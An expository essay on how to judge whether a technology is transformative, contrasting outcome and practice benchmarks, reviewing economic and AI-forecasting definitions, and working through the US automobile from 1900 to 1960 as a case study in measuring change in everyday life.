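# What Counts as a Transformative Technology: Judging by Understanding, Invention and Welfare or by Change in How Work Gets Done

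## What people mean by a transformative technology

A transformative technology makes deep, lasting changes to a society. Historians and economists apply the term to steam power, electricity, the automobile and the internet, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to both existing and hypothetical systems. There is no agreed test for whether a technology is transformative. People who disagree about a particular technology often have different tests in mind, and they can argue for a long time without noticing this.

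Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many later inventions would have been impossible without them. Yet Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey point out in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that lasers never set off the economic upheaval that came with most technologies of that reach. They attribute this to the way lasers fitted into the existing economy. Supermarkets that bought laser scanners, for example, still had tills, cashiers and queues.

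A technology can be called transformative because it has increased understanding, invention and human welfare (the outcome benchmark) or because it has measurably changed how people work and live day to day (the practice benchmark). Lasers easily meet the outcome benchmark but do badly on the practice benchmark. Cashiers no longer key in prices, but that is one task in one trade. Two people could agree on every fact about lasers and still disagree about whether the technology was transformative, because they are using different benchmarks.

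Both benchmarks depend on what would have happened without the technology, including what people would have used instead. A surgeon without a laser would often have used a scalpel, so the laser's contribution is the difference between the two operations, not the whole value of the patient's recovery.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population. It has two parts that are easily confused: how many people use the technology, and for how much of what they do. In a firm of 100 people, if everyone uses a program for an hour a month, the total is 100 hours of use. If only ten people use it, but all day every workday, the total is about 1,600 hours a month.

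Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Statistical offices publish it regularly, but it can't show by itself whether a technology meets the practice benchmark, because it measures how much people produce rather than how they work. An office can replace every typed memo with email and produce exactly what it did before, so flat productivity doesn't rule out a change in practice. Rising productivity doesn't establish one either, since a better motor can double a weaver's output while the weaver does the same job at the same loom.

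### General-purpose technologies

Economists have the most developed vocabulary for this, and it came out of a dissatisfaction with their own models. Until the 1990s most formal theories of growth treated technology as a single number that multiplied whatever an economy's capital and labour could produce. In a model like that, electricity and a better pen differ only in how far they push the number up. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg tried something less crude in a 1995 paper on what they called general purpose technologies, a class with three defining characteristics:

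- General applicability: a wide range of industries can use the technology as an input or a core component.
- Technological dynamism: it keeps getting better or cheaper, and quickly.
- Innovational complementarities: it makes innovation more worthwhile in the industries that use it.

Improvements in a technology and innovation by its users reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) describes this as a coordination game. Better electric motors give manufacturers a reason to redesign their factories. The manufacturers then buy more motors, which gives motor makers more reason to improve them. A promising technology can also stall when users wait for a better product while producers wait for more users.

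A general-purpose technology is one that people use widely, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. This definition overlaps with both benchmarks because it includes invention and wide use, but a technology can meet it without improving welfare or changing how people work.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar put time into the definition in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. On their account a general-purpose technology starts out with a lot of room for improvement and eventually comes to have wide use, many uses and many spillover effects, meaning effects on other technologies. The word "eventually" matters. The electronic computer plainly did not qualify in 1950 and plainly did in 1990, and nobody can name the year it crossed over. In their later review, Bekar and colleagues spell out six characteristics:

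- It develops alongside a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers.
- It makes possible later inventions that are not part of it, as electricity did for the computer.
- Some of those later technologies change the structure of the economy, and very often of politics and society too.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has many applications, or one generic application that most of the economy needs.
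- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

The requirement about substitutes is partly a response to the economic historian Alexander Field. He objected that a "general-purpose" innovation can be a marginal improvement on what people already had, giving the felt-tipped pen as his example, while a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin can have very large effects. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen has many close substitutes and so does not qualify as general-purpose. They agree about the cotton gin, since nothing in the theory stops other technologies from having effects just as large. "General-purpose" and "transformative" therefore overlap but are not synonyms, because a technology like the cotton gin may be transformative without being general-purpose.

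Scholars also disagree about what counts as general. A ship only moves objects from one place to another, but it can move almost any object for almost any trade. Bekar and colleagues therefore offer two definitions, identical except that the narrower one requires "many uses" and the broader one requires only wide use across most of the economy. They prefer the broader definition, which includes the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. In *Economic Transformations*, his review of the 2005 book, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) asks why the screw, which goes into nearly every mechanical device, shouldn't qualify if ships do. He argues that the book confuses inputs that have many uses, such as electric power, with outputs that have many uses, such as a sea voyage. Under the narrower definition, the automobile isn't a general-purpose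 technology, even though it shaped the suburbs.

Definitions of general purpose technologies differ on whether to include economic effects. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau included them in 2005, defining the class by its "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave them out, because requiring large effects would exclude any general purpose technology that lacked them, and they consider lasers an example. This seems right for building economic theory. Meeting all six of their characteristics is therefore evidence of a technology's reach, but how much it changed the economy has to be measured separately.

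### Transformative AI

Writers on AI, by contrast, have mostly started from the effects. The usual starting point is *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Holden Karnofsky was then helping to decide what Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, should fund, and he wanted a category for the largest effects anyone could reasonably imagine. His short definition of transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

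He knew that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. Under it, an AI system is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
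- It is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The description of AI scientists is close to the invention part of the outcome benchmark, and the description of jobs and wages is close to the practice benchmark. Karnofsky's definition joins the two with an "or", so two people who accept it can be waiting for different events, one for inventions from laboratories and the other for changes in offices and warehouses. Surveillance and weapons don't clearly belong to either benchmark. The definition includes them because Karnofsky cared about the size of the change, not only about whether it was welcome.

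The wording about jobs fixes the list of tasks at 2016. Otherwise the standard would keep changing, because people whose work a machine takes over tend to find other work, and their new jobs would count as work that machines had not yet mastered. "Most jobs" and "over half of wages" are also different thresholds. A system that could do all the world's well-paid desk work but could not plough, cook or lay bricks might reach the wage threshold well before the jobs threshold.

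The condition is about what AI could do, so a system able to do most jobs would satisfy the detailed definition even if employers, unions or governments kept it out of nearly all of them. It would still fail the practice benchmark. Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. An entry on the forum LessWrong distinguishes transformative AI from artificial general intelligence and superintelligence by saying that those terms refer to what an AI can do, while "transformative" refers to its effects. That is true of the short definition but only partly true of the detailed one.

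The bar is also much higher than the word "transformative" suggests. Three years later, Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who read the short definition misunderstood it. He attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar but usually refers to something far smaller.

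Economists have since tried to quantify the term. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain, or roughly the rate at which an economy gets more from the same inputs. If the historical average were 1 percent a year, a figure used here only for illustration, output from the same inputs would double in about 70 years. At 3 percent it would double in about 23 years, and at 5 percent in about 14.

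The number is useful because AI could fail to reach it, but it inherits the faults of the statistics. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* discusses work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If AI gave people many valuable things for free, welfare could rise a lot while measured GDP barely changed. The organisers of the conference that the introduction accompanies used a description of capability instead, borrowing the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. They meant millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. This description leaves out whether AI has changed anybody's life.

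### Degrees of transformation

People use "transformative" for everything from a useful gadget to the industrial revolution, which invites confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) divides the term into levels based on three properties of a change.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require practical irreversibility at every level. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group, with the knowledge and resources available once it has happened, could undo it. Electricity qualifies because taking it away now would very likely kill large numbers of people, at least through the collapse of healthcare and trade. Nuclear weapons qualify because governments cannot go back to planning wars as if nobody knew how to build them. But irreversibility can't be enough by itself, because nobody would call the QWERTY keyboard transformative.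 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention this layout, which was patented in 1878, is widely thought to be poor, and is now more or less impossible to replace.

Breadth and extremity do the rest. Breadth is how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity is how large the change is for its time. The levels follow:

- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
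- Transformative AI could bring change broad enough to reach most important aspects of life. The analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and one sign of this level would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
- Radically transformative AI would be just as broad, and extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress and well-being. Here the analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

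Karnofsky's short definition belongs at the radical level, while most business reports about AI transforming finance or retail describe changes that would hardly qualify even at the narrow level. Sorting the claims this way clears up a lot of confusion, but not all of it. Nuclear weapons count as narrowly transformative but fail both benchmarks, because they have had little effect on how most people spend a working day and it would be odd to list them under gains in welfare. Unlike the outcome benchmark, the scheme does not take into account whether a change is good. It also has no category for a change that is confined to one domain but has enormous consequences. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that breadth and extremity do not always go together, and say they treat them together for practical reasons.

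Each of their levels covers AI "with the potential" to bring about that degree of change, because they were writing for people who plan ahead, and nobody can observe a technology's effects before it has had any. Classifying technologies by their realised effects would give different answers. Bekar and colleagues observe that hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics that could make a general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide adoption. There is a case for including fuel cells if the test is potential, but not if it is effect.

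A verdict on realised effect also needs a date, because different verdicts on the computer in 1950 and 1990 are both correct. Such a verdict can be shown to be wrong. A claim that a technology has the potential to transform education is harder to disprove, because the potential may still be there after twenty years in which schools haven't changed. Judging by realised effect can mean a long wait, however, since large effects often arrive decades after the invention. It is also slightly awkward to tie irreversibility to potential, because people can only check whether a group could undo a change after the change has happened.

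Muehlhauser's 2019 note offers a position in between. He suggests in a footnote that much of the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not yet arrived. Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about AI reaching a point where its effect is similarly locked in, not about the effect itself. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply reliably to AI, because forecasters lack the knowledge of later events that lets historians say what was locked in by 1810.

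### What "comparable to the industrial revolution" would measure

Muehlhauser also did the most to give Karnofsky's comparison some numerical content. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, he lists aspects of human well-being, looks for a data series to represent each one back to 1000 BCE, and charts the six resulting series up to the year 2000.

| Series | What it shows | Weak point |
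|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | About 25 to 30 years before industrialisation, then a gain of about 36 years by 2000 | The early line is a smooth guess, without the dips that plagues must have caused |
| GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars | Roughly 90 to 200 until 1800, then 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000 | The early figures are rough reconstructions |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone for most of history, then a long fall | Estimates begin only in 1820 |
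| Energy captured per person per day | A very slow rise until just after 1800, then a steep one | Covers only the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity, standing in for technological power | All earlier differences look tiny beside the later rise | Covers the same leading regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | 0.69 percent in 1800, then a steep rise | Zero before 1800 is an assumption |

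All six bend sharply soon after 1800. Earlier changes are so small by comparison that GDP per person looks flat on the same chart, even though it roughly doubled and halved over the centuries. Neither the Black Death nor the world wars had a lasting effect close to that size. Muehlhauser illustrates the scale with a universal cure for cancer, which would add about 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less in the rest of the world. By his standard, curing cancer would not be transformative. Karnofsky meant a change on this scale, and readers who find the conclusion about cancer absurd have a good reason to prefer a lower bar.

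Muehlhauser openly acknowledges serious gaps in his data. He wanted a series for subjective well-being, meaning how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, and another for social well-being, which covers things like trust and relationships. Both are missing because nobody measured them until recently. The charts therefore show that people in 2000 were richer and healthier than before, but not whether they were happier. War-making capacity is a strange measure of welfare. He defends including it on the grounds that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can fly passengers and goods just as fast, which is a reasonable but limited argument. The charts also leave out the agricultural revolution, because it came before recorded history, so half of Karnofsky's comparison has no data to support it.

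None of the six series measures how people work, either. They don't cover the share of people who farm, the length of the working day or how many people work for wages. Almost all of what they measure falls under the outcome benchmark, so they would not register a technology that changed everybody's job without making people richer, healthier or freer.

The charts also describe a period rather than a single technology. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bend after 1800, and adds that this is "quite plausibly wrong". Even if the assumption is right, the charts don't show how much any one machine contributed. Mokyr notes that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar rated steam power a relatively minor factor in the industrial revolution before 1830.

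### Single inventions, clusters and systems

In an essay for Project Syndicate, Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long waves of technological change, distinguishes a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution. She defines a technological revolution as a tightly connected cluster of technologies and industries, usually with a cheap input that everyone needs and a new infrastructure, that can upend the whole economy. She counts five since the 1770s and argues that no single technology has ever upended the whole economy alone.

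Synthetic materials are Perez's best example. In the 1930s manufacturers learned from polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber what they could make from oil. The new materials soon entered every industry from textiles to construction. They replaced natural materials, changed production methods, made many skills redundant and wrecked the economies of several countries that had depended on exporting raw materials. That is an impressive record by either benchmark. Yet Perez treats synthetics as one development within the revolution of oil, the automobile and mass production, which was already well under way. She thinks AI is likewise one development within the revolution in computing and communications that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s.

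She is surely right that people credit one invention with what a dozen made possible, but it is less clear that her way of drawing the boundaries is the only one. She makes electricity a branch of the age of steel because generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. Bekar and colleagues rank electricity among the most pervasive general-purpose technologies in history. Both descriptions fit the facts. Every technology depends on some earlier one, and if that were enough to make electricity a branch of steel, steel would have to be a branch of coal. Her argument does establish that evidence for a claim about a cluster of technologies doesn't automatically support the same claim about a single technology within it.

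Vannuccini and Prytkova raised a related doubt about whether AI fits the definition of a general-purpose technology. They found that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In a United States Census Bureau survey covering 2017, no more than 3 percent of firms were using or testing any one of the listed AI technologies, and in 2019 AI-related job postings made up at most 2.4 percent of all postings in any sector. They found that AI was improving, but through joint advances in algorithms, chips and data that nobody could separate. They thought AI went beyond the definition on invention, because a general-purpose technology makes it more rewarding for others to invent, while AI takes part in the inventing. They also found that AI failed the requirement of having no close substitutes, because in most of its uses a firm could carry on with older software or people.

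They concluded that AI looks more like what historians of technology call a large technical system, an infrastructure with many interlocking parts and owners. They considered it premature, and possibly wrong, to call AI a general-purpose technology.

The adoption figures describe AI several years before ChatGPT, and current use has to be judged on current data. The finding about substitutes may not last either, since firms that reorganise around a technology lose the ability to go back. The argument that AI is a system and not a single thing seems weaker than it first appears. Bekar and colleagues define a general-purpose technology as a single technology "or closely related group of technologies", and they insist that no one artefact is ever the whole of it. Electricity, for example, includes generators, transformers, transmission lines and the knowledge of how to run them together. If electricity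 can qualify, being a system can't disqualify AI. The difference in how AI contributes to invention is more interesting, because it bears directly on the outcome benchmark whatever we call AI.

### Turning the word into a claim that can be tested

Most of these disagreements shrink once someone specifies exactly what is supposed to have changed, which takes six decisions. "The internet was transformative" is a convenient example to apply them to, because nearly everybody believes it and it is very vague.

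1. **The technology or cluster.** The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the internet as an example in its own right, next to semiconductors and digital technology. Perez puts all of these into one revolution. Take the narrow option here: the public network and the services that cannot run without it. Personal computers and office software are then outside the claim, and the internet gets no credit for the spreadsheet.

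2. **The population.** "Society" is too vague, since the answer for office workers in Chicago may differ from the answer for farmers in Chad. Take employed adults in the United States.

3. **The measure.** This is where the benchmarks part company, and a claim that tries to serve both will end up testing neither. For the practice benchmark, a suitable measure is the share of workers who spend at least an hour of the working day on tasks they do over the internet. It covers both parts of diffusion, the number of users and the amount of use. For the outcome benchmark the measure would have to be some gain in knowledge, invention or welfare.

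4. **The size of change.** Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but it has to come before the data, or people will pick one that suits the answer they already have. Say a rise of 50 percentage points. Someone who uses "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense should demand far more than this, and should look for it in figures like Muehlhauser's.

5. **The date.** A starting point of 1995 comes at about the time the United States government handed the network over to private companies. An end point of 2019 avoids the pandemic, when many people worked online because they had no choice.

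6. **The counterfactual.** Bekar and colleagues suggest a way to do this for electricity: imagine it gone, let people turn to their next-best alternative, and see what has no replacement. Telephone calls could give way to semaphore and a fast postal service. Electronic computers could not give way to anything. The step that matters is letting people substitute. Switching off the internet tomorrow would cause chaos, but that mostly measures how far firms have come to rely on it. The relevant comparison is an economy that never had it and made do with stand-alone computers, private data networks, telephone, fax and post. Commercial online services such as CompuServe, and Minitel in France, were running before the web existed, and without it they would presumably have grown.

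The full claim is that between 1995 and 2019, the share of employed US adults who spent at least an hour of the working day on tasks done over the internet rose by at least 50 percentage points, and that without the internet, most of those workers would have done these tasks in a substantially different way or not at all.

Either half of the claim could be false. The first would be false if surveys of how people spend their working time showed a rise of 30 points, however indispensable the internet felt to the people answering. The second half is harder to test because nobody has observed a United States with computers and no internet. The closest substitute is to compare firms or regions that got fast connections early with similar ones that got them late. If workers in the late group were already doing much the same tasks in much the same way over private networks, then the internet spread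 widely but changed working practice rather little.

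## Measuring change in everyday practice: the automobile

One figure seldom settles whether a technology meets the practice benchmark, because a machine can reach nearly every household and alter very little of what goes on there. It takes four measurements, in this order:

1. How many people use the technology.
2. For what share of the relevant activity they use it.
3. Whether they abandon the old method.
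4. Whether they rearrange places, schedules and jobs around the new one.

Each measurement in the list usually takes longer to show a change than the one before it, and its records are worse. This is a major reason people quote adoption figures so often.

Adoption rates can be a misleading measure of change. In a hypothetical town, 100 adults each make 40 trips a month, on foot or by streetcar. A car-hire firm opens, and soon 80 of them replace one trip a month with a ride in a hired car. Adoption is 80 percent, but hired cars account for only 80 of the town's 4,000 monthly trips, so the change in how people travel is 2 percent. Streetcar ridership has barely changed, and nobody has moved house or changed jobs.

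The automobile in the United States between about 1900 and 1960 is a good case to practise on, because some record survives for each of the four measurements and the measurements don't all change at the same time.

### Who had a car

The ownership series is excellent. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives a figure for every year. The figures in the column of cars per 100 people come from dividing the registration totals by the census population.

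| Year | Cars | Cars per 100 people | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 0.01 | no figure |
| 1910 | 458,377 | 0.5 | 10,123 |
| 1920 | 8,131,522 | 8 | 1,107,639 |
| 1930 | 23,034,753 | 19 | 3,674,593 |
| 1940 | 27,465,826 | 21 | 4,886,262 |
| 1950 | 40,339,077 | 27 | 8,598,962 |
| 1960 | 61,671,390 | 34 | 11,914,249 |

Car ownership rose sharply in the 1920s, from 6 cars per 100 people in 1919 to 19 in 1929 (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, *Transportation Revolution*, 2022). The Depression and the war then held it roughly level for fifteen years.

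Enthusiasts had expected this change sooner. In late 1900 Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years the large cities would have more automobiles than they then had horses (quoted in Flink 2010, *Car Culture*). Manhattan alone had 130,000 horses in 1900 and Chicago had 74,000, according to The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*. Pope was right about the direction of change but several years too early. In 1910 the entire country had fewer than half a million cars, against roughly three million horses living off farms.

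Registrations count vehicles, so a family with three cars is counted three times. Household figures are better for this purpose but scarcer. In 1920, 30 percent of farm households and 24 percent of other households owned a car. By 1960, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 2-8 Household Vehicle Ownership* (2015), 78.5 percent of households had at least one vehicle. The remaining 21.5 percent had none, and the same share had two or more.

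Even household ownership figures overstate how many people drove. An Indiana farm woman remembered that only her father was allowed to touch the family's car.

### What share of travel, and of what else

Nobody kept a yearly record of the share of American trips made by car. The census first asked people how they got to work in 1960, when about 64 percent went by private car, 12 percent by public transport and 10 percent on foot. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, estimated that cars accounted for about 90 percent of intercity passenger-miles that year. Neither figure can be reliably extended back to 1900.

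Vehicle ownership and use are only loosely connected, so registrations alone can miss most of a change in how much people drive. Between 1941 and 1943, during the Second World War, total motor vehicle registrations fell by about 11 percent. The miles those vehicles travelled fell by about 38 percent, according to federal estimates, because the government was rationing petrol and tyres.

Freight shifted to trucks more slowly. By the Commission's figures, railways carried about 75 percent of intercity freight in 1929, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile), and trucks about 3 percent. By 1960 the shares were about 44 and 22 percent. But the market had grown, and railways hauled more freight in 1960 than in 1929, so their loss of share does not mean that shippers abandoned them.

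All of these figures are based on the assumption that a car is for travelling. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, used farm journals, company archives and oral histories to study what rural Americans did with their cars, and found that they often used them as stationary sources of power. In 1903 a Kansas farmer named George Schmidt told readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the back axle, run a belt from one wheel, and drive a corn sheller, a grinder, a saw or a pump. Others ran hay balers, cider presses and washing machines this way. In 1915 a farmer in Maine had put his car to so many uses that the tax assessors couldn't decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery.

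Most carmakers disliked this. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them about it in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because the strain could damage the engine or the gears that drive the rear wheels. Accessory makers saw a market. By 1917 they were advertising kits that took power safely from the engine, and Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies selling kits that turned a car into a tractor. Ford, which was about to sell its own trucks and tractors, told dealers in 1916 that they could lose their dealerships for converting its cars.

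It is harder to say how common this was. Seven of 23 New York farm families interviewed for the study recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a power source, a hay rake or a pickup truck. A 1929 survey of 538 well-off Minnesota farms found cars on over 90 percent of them and did not mention belt power, but two-thirds of those farms had stationary engines and nearly half had tractors. Jacking up the car was probably a widespread stopgap for people who couldn't afford a second engine. Anyone applying the benchmark therefore has to find out what users do before choosing the "relevant activity", since a survey of trips would have recorded Schmidt's car as idle on days when it was running machinery.

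### What happened to the horses

Between 1910 and 1920, as the number of cars in the United States grew from half a million to eight million, Americans gave up nearly half their horses off the farm but kept about as many on it. The USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) separates animals on farms from those elsewhere, chiefly in towns and mines. Off the farm there were about 2.9 million horses in 1900, 3.2 million in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920. On the farm there were 18.3 million in 1900 and 19.8 million in both 1910 and 1920.

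Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report a slightly different count, with the off-farm total down to 380,000 by 1925. Farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Southeast AgNet (2026), using Agriculture Department figures, reports that they fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 4.1 million in 1954, while the number of tractors rose from 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million.

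Motor vehicles replaced the horse on the street a generation before they replaced it in the field, where the replacement was mostly the tractor. Early tractors could plough, harrow and drive a belt, but they couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could. A farmer might therefore buy a tractor in 1920, use it heavily, and still need a team of horses. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, uses this case to distinguish scale, the number of farms with a tractor, from scope, the number of jobs a tractor could do. Either can limit diffusion. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse also had reason to keep working it, even if he would never have bought another.

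Counting animals is a slightly crude way to measure this change, since a horse in a paddock may do no work. In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, more than the number of horses and mules on farms in 1954, although farmers had not gone back to ploughing with them. The amount of cropland used to grow feed is a useful check. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres in 1915, including 14 million for animals off the farm. The total fell to 65 million acres in 1930, including only 2 million for animals off the farm, and to 5 million acres in 1960. By then farmers had switched to other uses an area equal to about two-thirds of the cropland harvested in the Louisiana Purchase in 1920.

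### Homes, schools, shops and doctors

Rearrangement is the most demanding of the four measurements, and it is why people first called the car transformative. A family can easily sell its car, but doing so won't reverse the changes that came with widespread driving, such as the closure of a village school.

Before the car, rural families were isolated. Berger, in *Farmers, Flivvers, and Family Life*, cites a 1920 government circular according to which the average farm family had to travel three miles to church, five to market, six to the high school or the family doctor, and fourteen to a hospital. Driving a horse six miles and back on a bad road could take half a working day. Once a car shortened the journey, people drove past the nearest shop or church to a better one, and the nearest one often closed.

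The dated series here come from different offices and measure different things:

- **Homes.** On Census Bureau figures, about 7 percent of Americans lived in suburbs (metropolitan areas outside the central city) in 1910, 15 percent in 1940 and 31 percent in 1960.
- **Schools.** National Center for Education Statistics figures show about 149,000 public schools with a single teacher in 1930, 114,000 in 1940 and 20,000 in 1960.
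- **Doctors.** Gregg Meyer and Robert Gibbons, in a 1997 article on the decline of the house call, put home visits at about 40 percent of doctors' meetings with patients in 1930 and 10 percent by 1950.

The evidence on shops is descriptive. Berger quotes the historian Thomas Clark, who wrote that country stores in the South lost the long Saturday shopping trips on which parents bought their children's clothes, as families drove into town for ready-made ones.

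Doctors are the oddest of these cases because the car's effect on their practice reversed. Cars at first made house calls easier, since a doctor could visit more farms in a day. Later, patients had cars too and hospitals had equipment that no doctor could carry, so patients travelled to the doctor instead. Anyone who studied the change only up to 1920 would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Robert and Helen Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, in 1924 and 1925, while the car was still changing daily life there. They compared it with the same town in 1890 and published the results in 1929 as *Middletown*. At the end of 1923 Muncie had roughly two cars for every three families. One resident told them he could explain what was changing the country in four letters: A-U-T-O. The Lynds found that the car cut into mealtimes, especially the long Sunday dinner, and that in warm weather families ate a quick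 evening meal before going for a drive. They also reported that when boys and girls went out riding, they went without their parents about 40 percent of the time. Each of these changes is small, but they are changes in people's schedules, which car registrations don't measure. The 1890 baseline also makes them much better evidence than a resident's impression that everything is different now.

### Paid work

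Changes in paid work need separating from changes at home, because a technology can save hours in one and add them in the other.

The best figures are for farming. Olmstead and Rhode cite Agriculture Department estimates that in 1944 cars and trucks saved farmers 1.5 billion hours a year of hauling and travelling compared with 1917–21. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the work of 750,000 people. Tractors saved a further 1.7 billion hours, not quite half of it because farmers no longer had to feed, water and harness animals. Olmstead and Rhode's own cautious estimate is that by 1960 the tractor was saving 3.44 billion hours a year, equivalent to about a quarter of the people then working on farms. The tractor therefore accounts for a good deal of the rural depopulation that people credit to the automobile.

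In haulage, the teamster became a truck driver. He still drove goods, but he covered more ground and had no stable to clean. In selling, the car created a new occupation, the car dealer, and widened the territory of other occupations. Berger notes that growing numbers of farm women took jobs as home demonstration agents, driving from farm to farm to teach for the Department of Agriculture.

It is doubtful whether changes in car manufacture should count as effects of the car. Ford's moving assembly line cut the time needed to assemble a Model T chassis from about twelve and a half hours in 1913 to about an hour and a half the next year, and it turned skilled assembly into short, repeated tasks. Few changes in working practice have been more abrupt, but this one came from a way of organising production, which other firms went on to use for goods unrelated to cars. It counts as an effect of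 the car only to the extent that nobody would have developed the method without a car to build.

### Housework and leisure

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives with modern appliances still worked such long hours. Part of her answer is that the appliances often replaced somebody else's work. A coal stove spared the husband and sons from chopping wood but didn't reduce the woman's work of cooking. Standards also rose. When washing clothes became easier, families changed them more often.

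Her account of transport is the most striking part. In the nineteenth century, grocers' boys, pedlars and doctors came to the door. As families bought cars, shops dropped their delivery services, doctors stopped visiting, and the housewife took over the driving. Delivery boys had been paid for their hours on the road, but the housewife's driving was unpaid and didn't appear in any labour statistics.

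Kline and Pinch asked whether Cowan's thesis holds for farm women, and answered cautiously. Time-use studies of about two thousand farm women, nearly all from families with cars, found them still working a full week in the house, dairy, garden and poultry pen. But those women were probably better off than most, and the studies recorded much more about housework than about driving.

A 1919 letter describes how an Ohio woman used her family's car. She put that night's dinner in an insulated box that would cook it slowly, drove 41 miles to see her daughter in Cleveland, shopped there in the afternoon, and was home in time to serve a late supper. On other days she used the car to deliver butter and eggs. Before the family had it, going out meant skimping on the morning's chores and leaving her husband to get his own dinner. With the car she could do the chores, the deliveries and the dinner.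 She gained a business and a visit to her daughter, but no rest. A Massachusetts woman wrote in 1920 that the car had instead cut her workload and left time for the movies once or twice a week, and both accounts are probably accurate.

Leisure changed more clearly. A study of cars entering Yellowstone in 1926 found more than twice as many visitors from farming as from any other occupation, and many of these families could not have spent a month in the mountains if they had needed trains and hotels. Visits to friends became more frequent and shorter. Berger records that when a Department of Agriculture investigator asked a farm wife in the 1920s why her family had bought a car before indoor plumbing, she replied, "Why, you can't go to town in a bathtub!" In Pender County, North Carolina, families in nearly a third of the rural homes in one study fought over who got the car.

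### How much was due to the car?

Berger warns against attributing changes this large to a single machine, since electricity, radio and films were reaching the same families in the same years. Cars also need what economists call complementary innovations to be useful. These are the new equipment, skills, organisation or institutions that a technology needs before its full effect appears. For cars, an IWB Blog summary of work by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon lists roads, traffic laws, driver education, safety standards and liability insurance.

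Mass production arguably deserves part of the credit. In *The Model T*, Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025) attribute the car's shift from a luxury to a mass-market good in the United States between 1909 and 1919 partly to the Model T, which made up over 40 percent of American cars by 1917. They argue that other countries lagged behind partly because tariffs and the difficulty of producing outside Detroit made the Model T hard to copy abroad. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare states and counties and find signs that the Model T opened a new market among farmers and in poorer areas. Many of the people whose lives changed most in the 1920s could not have afforded a car in 1908.

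Nathaniel Baum-Snow's *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007) tests whether highways caused Americans to move to the suburbs. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of American central cities fell by 17 percent while that of metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72 percent. Comparing cities with many highways to cities with few would not settle the question, because officials may have built highways where people were already leaving. Baum-Snow therefore used a 1947 national highway plan, drawn up largely to connect distant cities and to serve defence. The number of highways planned for a city had little to do with whether its residents were about to move out, so he could treat it as close to random.

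He estimated that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18 percent, and that without the interstate system, central cities would have grown by about 8 percent instead of shrinking.

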